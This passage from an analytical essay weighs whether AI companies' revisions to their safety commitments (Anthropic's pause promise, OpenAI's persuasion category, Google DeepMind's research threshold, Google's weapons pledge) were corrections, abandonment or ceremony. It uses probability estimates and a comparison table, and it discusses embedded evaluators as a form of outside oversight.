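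Treating abandonment and correction separately changes the total and also shows how likely each one is. Suppose each starts at 25%. The company weakens the rule with probability 0.8 if it is abandoning a sincere promise and 0.6 if it is correcting a mistake, which keeps the average at 0.7. Given a weakening, the probability that the change is late and undisclosed is 0.4 for an abandoned promise and 0.05 for a corrected one. The outsider ends up with 72% for ceremony, 26% for abandonment and 2% for correction, so an honest correction is very unlikely, but there is still about a one in four chance that the company once meant what it said.

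Weakened clauses should also not be counted as separate pieces of evidence, because most of the changes in version 3.0 followed from a single decision to restructure the policy. In that version Anthropic weakened 56 existing commitments and changed four others without weakening them. Treating all these changes as independent, with the original probabilities, would move even odds to about 16,000 to one that the commitments were ceremonial, which is absurdly high.

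### Four revisions compared

The table applies the tests to four of the best-known revisions.

| Test | Anthropic's promise to pause | OpenAI's persuasion category | Google DeepMind's "2x" research threshold | Google's weapons pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had it cost the company anything? | Yes for safeguards; no known pause | Cost of testing; no known delay | Unknown | Yes, Pentagon work |
| Was it about to bind? | Probably within two years | Unknown; scores had reached medium, not high | Unknown | Probably, as rivals took defence work |
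| Can outsiders check the reason? | Partly | Partly; OpenAI did not say which criteria it failed | No; Google gave no reason for dropping the figure | Partly |
| Did equal protection replace it? | Not for future models | No | No | No |
| Did the company disclose the change? | Yes in 2026, not in 2024 | Yes | Only as a "sharpened" definition | Not in its announcement |
| Has it reversed the change? | No, but it announced a temporary delay in November 2026 | Partly, in a document for regulators | No known reversal | No |

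Google's weapons pledge was not ceremonial in its early years, when it contributed to the company's withdrawal from bidding on a large Pentagon contract. The later history looks like abandonment, since Google dropped the pledge when competitors were already taking defence work and has since signed a broad agreement of its own. Its leaders may also have changed their minds about whether military work is wrong. That would be different from correcting a design flaw or giving in to competitive pressure, but outsiders would struggle to tell a sincere change of mind from a convenient one.

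Anthropic's duty to build ASL-3 safeguards changed what many employees did, but its duty to pause if stronger safeguards were not ready was never tested. The grey zone supports Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic had to correct something, but it does not explain why the company removed the duty to pause along with the faulty trigger. The cost of a pause explains that more easily. Anthropic seems most likely to have abandoned a real commitment to pause, though the commitment may have been ceremonial.

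Correction is a more plausible explanation for OpenAI's change to its persuasion category. The company announced the change and said publicly that its tests missed much of the danger. But it did not replace them with better tests that could hold back a release. No model is known to have scored high enough for the rule to block it, so outsiders have never seen whether OpenAI would have obeyed it. Manipulation has since returned in a document for regulators, which shows that legal duties can bring a subject back but is weak evidence of what the company wanted in 2025.

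Google DeepMind looks worst on the tests that outsiders can apply, because it gave no reason for removing the figure and did not replace it with anything firmer. But outsiders don't know the most important fact, which is how close research inside the company was to twice its 2020–2024 pace. If it was close, the edit removed the figure just before the comparison became awkward, but if it was far off, the edit may have been careless tidying. Until Google releases this data, outsiders should not count its absence as evidence for or against the company.

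### What a published text cannot show

A framework states what a company has publicly committed to do, but the company's practice can be stricter or looser. OpenAI, for example, kept up much of its outside testing after it stopped promising to. Mowshowitz suspected that by the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was already approving models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. If so, version 3.0 changed the published policy more than the company's decision-making.

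It can be hard to tell from outside whether a rule is working. If a team starts a training run a month late because it expects to miss a security standard, the public sees only a later launch and may blame a chip shortage. When a company weakens a rule, outsiders can compare the old text with the new one. Outsiders who study revisions will therefore tend to notice the commitments that failed and miss some that worked.

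Insiders can fill part of this gap, but they have their own interests. Karnofsky revealed disagreements and pressures that were not in any changelog, but he was also defending a rewrite he had led. Habryka's evidence is largely his memory of private conversations. Both accounts could be accurate, because employees in different teams may have held quite different beliefs about the same promise.

Independent observers with access to the company's daily work would be better placed to judge. In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and has begun working with them. They might see whether a threshold changes anyone's plans, or whether managers press for a convenient test result. They arrived too late to observe Anthropic's debate over version 3.0, but they could observe how the company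 responds the next time a rule becomes hard to keep.

They might also be able to judge a promise in the same essay. Amodei thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise has no exception for competitors, so in one respect it is stronger than anything in Anthropic's current policy. But it depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe, so if Anthropic never stops, the public will not be able to tell whether they broke the promise or never lost their confidence.
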